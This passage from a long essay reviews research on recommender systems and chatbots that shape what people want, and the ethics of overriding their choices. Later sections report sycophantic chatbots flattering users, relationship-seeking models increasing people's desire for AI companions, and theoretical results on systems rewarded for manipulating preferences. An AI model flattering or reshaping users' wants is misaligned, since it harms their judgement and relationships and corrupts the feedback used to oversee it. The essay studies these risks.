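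In Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 working paper, the average TikTok user asked for $59 to leave alone, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, herself included. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10. Setting the value of a month without TikTok on campus at zero makes the TikTok figures easier to compare:

| Situation | Value to the average user |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everybody uses it, including her | −$28 |
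| Everybody else uses it and she does not | −$87 |

If she leaves alone, she goes from −$28 to −$87, which is why she asks for $59 to leave. As long as her friends stay, staying is the better of her two options, so she is neither giving in to temptation nor mistaken about her own interests. Each of her friends is in the same position.

A preference model could perfectly predict that a user will open TikTok tonight but miss that she would most like it banned for everyone. That outcome would never appear in the model's data, because no single user can choose it. An assistant designed to serve only her real interests wouldn't help either, since blocking the app for her alone would leave her worse off. Railton's fully informed adviser would probably also tell her to stay on TikTok and vote for a ban.

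Given this result, the $100 that Facebook users asked for to leave may have included compensation for being left out while everyone else stayed. That part of the price reflects a harm that Facebook's popularity causes to people who leave, so it is a mistake to count it as a benefit of Facebook.

However, the students were valuing something none of them had tried, and people may make up a price for an unfamiliar experience on the spot, as the experiment with the professor's poetry reading suggested. Some students may also have been expressing a moral opinion about TikTok, or concern for classmates who use it too much. Such errors could more easily account for the $10 for Instagram than the $28 for TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues nevertheless report that, for both platforms, users' overall gain is positive by the standard measure but negative once they count the harm to non-users.

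### What Twitter's ranking selected

Having people leave a platform tests the effect of the whole platform, so testing the ranking alone requires comparing feeds on the same platform. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two versions of the feed for each of 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, which it selects by predicting replies, retweets and other engagement. At the same moment, it collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Because users choose whom to follow, the second set shows roughly what they would see based on that choice alone.

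The users then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The figures below show how the engagement-ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
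| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Readers slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked, and those tweets made them happier as well as angrier. Twitter's own experiments had also found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. But the political tweets the algorithm picked were angrier, and readers said they wanted them less.

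Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed was bound to do well on stated preference, because they used the same answers to build and evaluate it. More informatively, its tweets were less angry, sad and anxious than those in the engagement-ranked feed and left readers happier.

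This feed was also less partisan than Twitter's own, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many on the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preference showed people less of their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did, but more of their own political group. The results for race and religion are consistent with the idea that this kind of favouritism is impulsive and that reflection corrects it. But people seem to favour their political allies on purpose, so asking them what they want brings that favouritism into the feed.

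Changing how the feed broke ties removed much of the problem. Suppose a user wants eight of twenty tweets, is indifferent to seven and rejects five. A ten-tweet feed must then include two of the seven, and the original version chose them at random. When Milli and colleagues instead favoured tied tweets that weren't hostile to political opponents, the feed contained far less hostility and no longer showed people more of their own side. Users lost nothing by their own account, since they had said they were indifferent to the tied tweets.

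The pool held only twenty tweets, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. People might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if there were more to choose from. Nobody used the third feed, so the audit doesn't show how people would have felt after using it for a month.

### Ranking by answers on a live platform

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company uses survey answers to rank short videos on Facebook. Meta asks a random sample of viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer from 1 to 5. A model trained on these answers predicts how other viewers would respond, and Facebook moves videos with high predicted ratings up the feed. When Meta's earlier rule, which inferred interests from behaviour, picked out a video as a match, it was correct only 48.3 per cent of the time.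 The new model was correct 63.2 per cent of the time.

In Meta's test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent, and engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. If those figures are right, a platform can give people more of what they say they like without losing their attention, which is the most encouraging result for platforms in any of these experiments. But the figures come from the company itself, and its rating question is narrow. At midnight, Ruth could truthfully give a video about medieval bridges a 5 and still wish she were asleep. Better-matched videos might keep her up later, and Meta would record that as an improvement in both ratings and engagement.

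*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested feeds based on researchers' ideas of a good feed instead of users' ratings. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). Some feeds moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, some added reliable news, and others replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or that both parties might like. A control group saw the ordinary feeds. Participants did not know which version they had, which removes a weakness of the deactivation studies.

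On average, the five new rankings reduced political hostility by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and they lowered an index of good experiences on the platforms by 0.038 standard deviations. The feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes caused most of that drop. Both added posts from accounts that people did not follow, which may have displaced posts they valued.

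These effects are tiny, perhaps partly because the extension worked only on computers and people mostly use social media on their phones. They still suggest that what is good for a country's politics can differ from what its citizens enjoy reading. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a platform doesn't necessarily lose its audience by making its feed less divisive.

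### Letting users steer

Users could set the criterion for their feeds themselves, instead of leaving the choice to a company or a research team. In Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 arranged a news feed for an invented person according to values such as accuracy and diversity. They rated the result as more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. But they were judging their own work on the invented person's behalf, and the researchers had excluded volunteers whose behaviour already matched what they said they wanted.

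*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) runs a more basic test of whether people can recognise a feed re-ranked by values they picked, and whether this gets harder as they pick more. Recognition matters because people have little reason to keep adjusting a control if they can't see what it does. Some then try other methods. *PILOT* (2025) notes that users develop theories about the algorithm and deliberately change their behaviour to influence it. For example, Ruth might let a documentary play while she washes up, hoping to get more of them. This looks like a revealed preference in the log, but she is deliberately trying to tell the system what she wants.

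*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studied 15 people using a browser extension for YouTube Shorts over ten days. The extension let them write down what they wanted to see more of or avoid. For eight of them, it also asked short questions in the feed, suggested new preferences, and kept adjusting the feed in the background by imitating clicks and inserting videos. The other seven had to open a separate page and start each adjustment themselves.

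Those seven revised a preference only once between them in ten days, while the eight averaged 11.5 revisions each. The seven started fewer than two adjustments each, and one forgot that the extension existed. They had volunteered and written down preferences, yet they still didn't go back to the page. When users neglect a platform's settings page, then, that is weak evidence that they don't want control.

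The eight saw feeds in which 49 per cent of videos matched what they had asked to see more of, compared with 20 per cent for the others, and they felt more in control. They also gave higher ratings for whether their time was well spent, but with so few people that difference could easily be due to chance. The higher match rate is partly circular, because the extension suggested some of the preferences and then supplied videos to fit them.

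Requests to avoid things worked less well, with no significant difference between the groups. Most preferences were about topics, such as New York restaurants or the history of the Beatles, and few were about the pace of the feed or how compulsively people watched. Ruth could have used the extension to see more videos about bridges and fewer pranks, but still have stayed up watching until one in the morning.

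## Studies of how repeated use changes what people want

The YouTube extension suggested some of the preferences that it then satisfied. A recommender may do much the same without being designed to. Suppose a video service predicts in January that Ruth will enjoy pranks and fills her feed with them, and by March she does enjoy them. The prediction was correct, but if the service had predicted cookery instead, she might now like that just as much. Researchers could not tell from her viewing log whether the service had discovered her taste or produced it. To find out, they have to randomly vary what people see and compare the results.

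### Ratings that follow the prediction

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether a recommender's ratings influence people's own. In two of them, people saw the system's rating of a television programme and gave their own straight after watching. Their ratings moved towards the displayed one, and moved further when the researchers had shifted it further. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just responding to any number they saw.

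Showing people predicted ratings can make a recommender look more accurate than it is, because their own ratings may move towards the predictions. Suppose Ruth would give a programme 3 stars if she saw no prediction, and that her rating moves 40 per cent of the way towards any prediction she sees. If the system shows 5, she gives 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. The system's error is then 1.2 stars, when it would have been 2 if she had not seen the prediction. If the system shows 3.8 for the next programme of the same kind, she gives 3.32, and the time after that 3.13, so the error gradually disappears. But this assumes that her own opinion stays at 3. If watching such programmes for weeks changes how much she enjoys them, her ratings may settle somewhere else, and nobody could tell why from the ratings alone.

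In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), the same research group later asked people how much they would pay for digital songs. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned random star ratings, which participants believed a system had calculated from their tastes. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management, each extra star raised the price people would pay by 10 to 15 per cent. The researchers found similar effects when they distorted a real system's recommendations, and even when participants had to listen to a sample of the song before naming a price.

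By contrast, star ratings, download counts and recommendations had no influence on buyers in *Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2020), who spent real money on songs and could explore them at leisure. The difference may arise because choosing between songs is more familiar than naming a price for one. If so, displayed predictions influence people most when they have the least settled preferences to predict.

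### Telling bad matches that they are good ones

The dating website OkCupid calculates a "match percentage" for each pair of users. The company's president, Christian Rudder, thought it predicted relationships very well because it correlated with how long people's conversations lasted and whether they exchanged contact details. But he worried that it might work only because users believed it. Rudder (2014) describes in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* how the company showed some pairs a false percentage and told them the correct one afterwards.

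Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users* gives the chance that a pair exchanged at least four messages, which was OkCupid's measure of a real conversation:

| | Site displayed 30% | Site displayed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual match 30% | 10% | 17% |
| Actual match 90% | 16% | 20% |

When pairs saw correct match percentages, 20 per cent of good matches had a conversation, compared with 10 per cent of bad ones. When good and bad matches saw the same percentage, the gap shrank to 6 points if that percentage was low and 3 if it was high. Showing a high percentage instead of a low one raised the conversation rate by 7 points for bad matches and 4 for good ones, so the display mattered about as much as the match. Anyone with only the company's ordinary data would have attributed the whole 10-point difference to compatibility.

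Rudder concluded that the suggestion makes people actually like each other. A reader called Jennifer objected in the comments that it may only make them more patient. Because the site had rated them above 90 per cent, she had talked for two hours with dates who bored her. She suggested asking people what they thought of each other some weeks later. Her objection seems right. The post also doesn't give the number of pairs, and because a high percentage led more people to write a first message, the conversations in the two columns may have involved different kinds of people.

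### Judging a change by the wants before or after it

If a system can change what people want, someone has to decide which of their wants to judge it by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice mathematically. In their model, a person's reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ. The system's actions can change θ, so the person may value the same action differently before and after the change. A plan's value is the sum of the rewards from its steps, and this sum depends on whether each step is valued using the person's initial θ, their final θ, or their θ at that step.

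Suppose a service can show Ruth either her usual mix of videos or only pranks for four weeks. She dislikes pranks now, but one week of them would change her taste.

| | Value of an ordinary week | Value of a week of pranks |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is now | 2 | −6 |
| Ruth after a week of pranks | 1 | 5 |

The three standards then give these totals:

| Whose preferences count | Four ordinary weeks | Four weeks of pranks |
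|---|---|---|
| Ruth's at the start | 8 | −24 |
| Ruth's at the end | 8 | 20 |
| Ruth's in each week | 8 | −6 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 9 |

By the first standard, the service should leave her feed alone. By the other two, it should turn her into someone who likes pranks. The final standard would recommend this even for a single week, because the Ruth who exists at the end of that week values it at 5. The week-by-week standard recommends it only if the plan is long enough to make up for the bad first week. Over *T* weeks, that means

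−6 + 5(*T* − 1) > 2*T*

which holds from the fourth week on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible states of mind, where the change is permanent. If the person's average reward in the long run is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead and counts each moment's preference will always bring the change about.

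Ruth's initial preferences may not always be the right standard. Suppose the second plan is swimming lessons. She is afraid of water, hates the first week, and then loves it. Every number in the tables could stay the same, yet most people would now think the change a good one, and judging by her initial preferences would rule it out. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence looks desirable, so the numbers alone may not identify the right standard.

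Keeping to initial preferences can also cause harm. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a user, Charlie, wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging them. In a third, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that kept to his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

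Making a system look only one step ahead removes the reward for slow manipulation, but such a system will choose clickbait, because the user's loss of trust comes later. This was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The most cautious requires every version of the person to find the plan at least as good as having no system. If "no system" means ordinary weeks, this rule forbids the pranks, because the present Ruth would lose 32 points, but it also forbids the swimming lessons for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight standards either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They take some comfort that people can, without a theory of how to do it, help friends whose wants change.

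These results describe what would earn a system a high score. They don't show that any existing system changes people in this way, and it would take trials to measure how much such systems do. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders that plan ahead to get clicks come closest to the moment-by-moment standard, and that the usual training of chatbots resembles the final one, because people rate an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

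### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

The largest of these trials compares how much people like a chatbot with how much they come to want it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of one language model by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity or subtracting it. The versions ranged from a cold, formal one to a warm one that joked and claimed to have feelings and experiences. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version, and to conversations about either personal matters or government policy. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

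After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

Other measures moved the opposite way. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

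| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek an AI companion in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions, while people's sense that the model understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists know from addiction. A moderately warm model had the strongest effects, and the warmest version put people off. Conversations with the warm versions improved people's mood at the time, but this benefit also faded.

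Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the extra 5.8 points reflect a preference that the model helped to produce. A company that surveyed its users at the end of the month would find more demand for companionship and could sincerely say it was meeting that demand. Someone may have learned from experience that they enjoy such conversations, so the new preference isn't necessarily a mistake. But the trial offers little evidence that people wanted more because the conversations were doing them good. It also doesn't support claims that warmth causes serious harm, since the data on emotional health rule out an average effect of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

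The topic of conversation seems to have mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, at the start of the month, those who discussed personal matters were no worse off and those who discussed policy were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the people who discussed personal matters missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, but they had not assigned people to the two groups at random.

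They also sorted participants into four classes by whether their liking and wanting had each risen or fallen, and found that 23 per cent wanted the model more while liking it less. If everyone's trends were noise, about a quarter would fall into each class, so that share is less alarming than it sounds. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern.

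The trial measured wanting mostly by asking people about their feelings and intentions. To test behaviour, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end. 44 per cent did, but the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. Because the trial also set how often people talked to the model, it can't show whether they would have talked to it more and more if they had chosen for themselves.

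Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations exaggerate how much people will like a warm model in the long run. The warm versions' lead shrank with repeated use, but they were still ahead after twenty conversations, so a developer who waited a month for the ratings would still have chosen a warm version. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the cold versions would have caught up after about twelve more conversations.

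### Answers that flatter

Developers call a chatbot *sycophantic* if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effects in a study published in *Science* in 2026. A 2025 version reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

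Here people's immediate ratings favour the answers with the worse effect, if it is worse. Someone whose partner has bullied them for years may be right to stop apologising, and a friend who told them so would deserve a high rating. But across many ordinary quarrels, people probably aren't as blameless as a flattering model makes them feel. The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later made peace.

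A 2026 paper by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues extends the concern to longer use. Its title states that sycophantic AI makes human interaction "feel more effortful and less satisfying over time". If that is right, flattery could also raise a chatbot's ratings by making the user's friends seem worse in comparison.

### Second thoughts two days later

A simple remedy would be to ask people for their ratings later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends. It prompts them to rate the conversation again when it detects an email on the same topic that shares many of the same words, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about a trip. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

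Trust fell most clearly. Participants changed 40 of their trust ratings, 32 of them downwards, and the average drop was 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of relevance, accuracy and clarity also fell on average, and ratings of harmfulness rose, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The drop in trust was only just significant (*p* = 0.045), and with five tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23 per cent if the tests are independent. The drop may also partly reflect the limit of the scale, since participants who started at 5 could only lower their rating.

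The participants' own accounts are more informative. One woman confidently emailed her colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then lowered her rating when a colleague told her the policy had been repealed. Another participant raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the topic of his school project. But a third said that the repeated questions had made her more critical of the chatbot's praise. Without a comparison group, Gebreegziabher and colleagues can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of being asked twice. A matching email also doesn't show that someone acted on the answer, and 69 per cent of the conversations they captured were about homework.

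The woman's second rating was better than her first because she had learned a fact that did not depend on the chatbot. After a month with a warm or flattering chatbot, a person's rating may be less trustworthy than an early one, because the chatbot has had time to influence it. Delaying the rating therefore helps most when the person can test the answer in practice, as with a recipe or a train time. A later rating of advice about a quarrel may be better informed but also more influenced by the chatbot.

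### The argument about "alignment myopia"

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind define *alignment myopia* as a focus on people's immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. They argue that developers train chatbots on quick ratings of single answers, which reflect relief, confidence and convenience but do not capture slow changes in people's skills, relationships and sense of control over their lives. They want developers to train models for long-term well-being as well.

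The paper supports this position with other people's studies instead of new data. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. But Denton and colleagues also cite benefits. AI companions can reduce loneliness, especially for people who already have a moderate circle of friends, and practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make someone more confident in the real one. Older tutoring programs improved learning, and newer ones may do so if their designers structure how students use them. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily follow a chatbot's personal advice but are no better off for it.

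Even the worrying studies suggest only that some ways of using AI have bad effects over time, not that training on immediate ratings caused those effects. Kirk and colleagues made their model warmer by altering it directly. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found more relationship-seeking behavior in the newer ones. That trend is consistent with training on ratings being the cause, but companies could have wanted friendlier products for other reasons. Denton and colleagues say that current training methods are not the only cause of the risks they describe.

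Denton and colleagues point out that recommender companies have already tried to account for longer-term effects, mostly by measuring whether users keep coming back. By that measure, a chatbot that left people sadder each time they said goodbye and more eager for AI companions could count as a success, even if it did them no good. They don't propose a single definition of well-being to replace this measure, because standards differ between cultures and a company that chose one for its users would risk paternalism.

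To test this claim more directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on immediate ratings and one on ratings given a month later, and randomly assign people to use one of them. They would also need to measure something besides ratings, such as whether users had resolved their quarrels or could still do their work without help, because using either copy might lead people to prefer it.

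## Ethical arguments about overruling what a person says

Suppose researchers solve these problems and a model can predict better than Ruth how satisfied she will be with an evening. At eleven o'clock, it predicts she will be glad in the morning if she stops now, but she says she wants another video. Unlike an unconscious patient, she can object. The question is whether the service may overrule her.

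### Berlin's warning about the real self

In the lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin traced how the ideal that people are free when they govern themselves can end up justifying coercion. If each person has a rational higher self and an impulsive lower one, governing oneself means keeping the higher self in charge. A ruler or party may then claim to know what every rational self wants, force people to do it, and tell them it is what they really wanted.

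Berlin accepted that coercing someone for their own good may occasionally benefit them. He objected to the claim that this isn't coercion because the person's real self has agreed. He called that a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what someone would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

If the service locks Ruth's screen and explains that its designers think she needs sleep, she knows that someone has overruled her and can argue about it. If it tells her that she wanted to stop, it denies that there is any disagreement. Kleinberg and colleagues call the patient self's preferences the "actual" ones. That label is harmless in an equation, but it would be a bad reason to give Ruth for locking her screen. Her informed preference might still be a good guide to what to recommend, as long as nobody treats a hypothetical preference as consent. The stakes are lower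 than in Berlin's examples because Ruth can delete a video app, but she might not be able to escape a system that controlled her bank account or her medicines.

### Mill's two arguments

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that a competent adult's own good is never a sufficient reason to force them to do something. He argued that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have only general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the particular case. He also argued that people develop judgement and self-control by making their own choices, much as they develop muscles by using them, and he thought it mattered that a person's way of life was their own.

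Better prediction weakens the argument from knowledge. A model that has learned from hundreds of Ruth's evenings relies on her own history rather than a general presumption, and if it forecasts her satisfaction better than she does, she no longer has the advantage on that subject. She may still know something about tonight that isn't in her log. Mill also pointed out that people have a stronger interest in their own well-being than outsiders do. A company could use a forecast of Ruth's regret to protect her or to time its advertisements, and greater accuracy would help with either.

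But better prediction doesn't weaken the argument that choosing is valuable. A service that always stopped the videos at the best moment would give Ruth good nights but no practice in stopping. This matters more for some choices than for others. People learn little from deciding whether to watch another prank video, and they happily let a navigation app pick their route. Autoplay also starts the next video without asking Ruth to choose. If choosing is valuable, that is a reason to have the service stop and ask her rather than leave it as it is.

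Mill allowed some exceptions. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of an accident, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. Someone who wanted to lock Ruth's screen could argue that she is too absorbed to reflect at 11:40. But any good film absorbs people, so this exception could remove most of the protection Mill's principle gives. The exception seems to justify interrupting her long enough for her to think, and then the decision is hers again.

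### Finding out and making up one's mind

"What do I want?" can be a request for information or for a decision. The philosopher Richard Moran examines this difference in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Someone who wonders whether he wants to go to a party normally decides by thinking about who will be there and how far away it is, rather than by studying his own past behaviour. His answer has a special authority because he is settling the question, whereas an observer could only predict how he will settle it. Razinsky cites Moran to support the objection that algorithms can't know people "better" than they know themselves.

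Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can look at his record and predict that he will be gambling again by Friday, and the prediction may be sound. But if he treats it as the answer to whether he should keep trying to stop, he has abandoned a resolution that was up to him to keep.

The point hardly applies to simple tastes. If Ruth wonders whether she will like coriander, she can't decide to like it, and a forecast from similar people's ratings may be what she needs. She has a decision to make only if she asks whether to acquire the taste, as people sometimes do with olives or opera.

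Her late evenings raise both questions. The model may well predict better than she can how tired she will be tomorrow, but she should decide whether to stop. She presses play nine times out of ten. Giving in to that record would be foolish, and so would ignoring it because she has now decided to change. It gives her a good reason to leave the phone in the kitchen, but no reason to press play again.

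A prediction is least able to settle Ruth's choice of career. If a model gives a 95 per cent chance that she will train to restore bridges, that is no reason for her to do it, just as a 95 per cent chance that she will keep her job would be no reason to keep it. It would help her more to learn that people like her rate their lives 7 out of 10 after such training and 6 in jobs like hers. But she would still have to decide how much satisfaction matters compared with money or the worth of the work, and in doing so she would partly be deciding what kind of person to be.

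Moran's argument is about what Ruth wants, not what is good for her. She can make up her mind with full authority and be wrong about the consequences, so there may still be a case for intervening.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

The case for steering people starts from the fact that someone has to arrange the options. Martin takes whichever dish is at the front of the canteen counter, and the canteen has to put something there. Autoplay has to be on or off when Ruth installs the app. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue in *Nudge* (2008) that whoever arranges the options should try to make people better off, "as judged by themselves". They recommend *nudges*, which steer people without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost.

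Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a savings plan in which employees agree to put part of each future pay rise into their pension, and can leave at any time. At the first company to try it, people who joined went from saving 3.5 per cent of their pay to 13.6 per cent over 40 months, and four in five stayed through four pay rises. Staying is some evidence that they thought the plan was good for them, but the plan deliberately uses inertia, which would also have kept them in it.

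In "Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI" (2024), Sunstein extends the approach to AI systems that help people choose products. A buyer might compare a £20,000 car that uses £1,500 of fuel a year with a £22,000 car that uses £900. Over five years the first costs £27,500 and the second £26,500, but many buyers look mainly at the purchase price. A "choice engine" could show them the total or recommend the car with the lower total. Sunstein wants buyers to keep much of their freedom to choose because they care about different things. He also warns that self-interested companies could use such engines to exploit people's biases, and that AI systems may have biases of their own.

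Cars are a favourable example because most buyers who see the sum will agree that they had overlooked something. Ruth's judgements conflict even when she has overlooked nothing. In a 2018 article, Sunstein acknowledged that "as judged by themselves" is ambiguous. Some people have a clear preference and only need help satisfying it, like a driver using navigation, and others want help with self-control. Still others would be content with whichever option a nudge led them to, or would have later preferences that depend on the nudge. Their own judgement doesn't identify one arrangement as the best, so Sunstein suggests investigating their welfare directly, or looking at what informed people select when they have to make an active choice.

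Ruth counts as someone who wants help with self-control only if her regret the next morning matters more than her fond memories a year later. The economist Robert Sugden objects that people who admit to breaking their resolutions haven't asked anyone to enforce them. Investigating Ruth's welfare directly would avoid relying on either of her judgements, but it requires a standard other than her own opinion, and Sunstein and Thaler's phrase was appealing because it seemed to make such a standard unnecessary.

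### Asking in advance to be held to a plan

Sugden's objection doesn't apply if Ruth has asked for enforcement. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they overrule him by following his earlier instructions. The same reasoning could justify a service that locks Ruth's phone at midnight because she requested it at nine, and it requires no theory about her real self.

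An advance request can still be a poor guide. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a pregnant woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during labour even if she demands it. When she does demand it, she may be giving in to the temptation her request was meant to guard against, or she may have learned how bad the pain is, which is a reason to reconsider the request. Ruth has spent dozens of evenings watching videos, so she is unlikely to learn anything new about them at midnight. But if her sister phones in tears, the lock shouldn't cut off the call, because Ruth wasn't thinking of such a call when she asked for the lock.

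In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill warned against trusting people's judgement when they make irrevocable decisions about what will be best for them in the distant future. A lock that expires after a month, and that Ruth can change with a day's notice, mostly avoids this danger. The delay means that Ruth still decides, but on the following day instead of at midnight. The time limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment had a similar delay.

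### Approval afterwards

If nobody asked in advance, a defender of intervention can appeal to later approval. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are making a wager that the child will come to see the restrictions as wise. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, include a similar test in a mathematical framework for AI systems that change what people want. They judge a whole course of interaction, τ, from the person's preferences at its end, θ_T, and accept it only if

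*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here *D* is high if the person would by then have preferred some readily available alternative, and ε is how much dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. Ruth's swimming lessons and her four weeks of pranks would both pass this test, as they would the final-preference standard that Carroll and colleagues examined.

Approval is strong evidence that a system helped someone only if people it didn't help are much less likely to approve. Suppose half of a system's interventions do people good. If 90 per cent of the people it helps approve, and 30 per cent of the others do, then it has helped 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent, of those who approve. If the system is persuasive enough that 80 per cent of the others approve, that figure drops to 53 per cent. Approval would then be almost worthless as evidence, even if it were always sincere, because 53 per cent is barely more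 than the half we started with.

Kanwal and Tran recognise that a system can win compliance by shaping what people want, so they add other conditions. One is that the person's factual errors must not increase, but Ruth can come to like pranks without believing anything false. Another limits conflict between a person's momentary wants and their goals and values, but a system could meet it by making Ruth stop caring about sleep.

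Their limit on influence is more promising. It compares the person's expected preferences with what they would be under a baseline, such as no intervention, and caps both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. If the videos raise the value Ruth puts on a week of pranks from −6 to 5, the gap is 11 points. The sum is 110 after ten weeks and 572 after a year. Any lasting change, including a lasting love of swimming, will therefore eventually exceed a fixed cap on the sum.

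Kanwal and Tran allow for other baselines, such as a human tutor when the system is educational. If an ordinary swimming teacher would have given Ruth the same love of water, the gap is zero. But whoever picks the baseline then largely decides which influences are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing wants reflect something harmful, such as addiction. They don't claim to have found the correct conditions, and they see making such choices explicit as an advantage of their framework.

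Ruth's approval would be better evidence if she knew how the service had influenced her when she gave it, and better still if she had also approved of the plan beforehand. Researchers could also randomly assign people to another feed and check whether they approved of that one just as much.

### From asking to deciding

A service that doubts Ruth's choice can do several things short of overruling her.

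| What the service does at eleven | What it has to get right | What Ruth loses if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether she wants to carry on | When to interrupt | A few seconds |
| Informs her that she was glad of two of her last ten late nights | The record | She may decide on the basis of a false figure |
| Advises her to stop | How she will feel, and how much that matters to her | Little if she feels free to ignore it |
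| Adds friction, such as a minute's wait before each video | Whether she often regrets carrying on | A minute each time |
| Decides, by locking the app until morning | Whether tonight is an exception | The rest of the evening |

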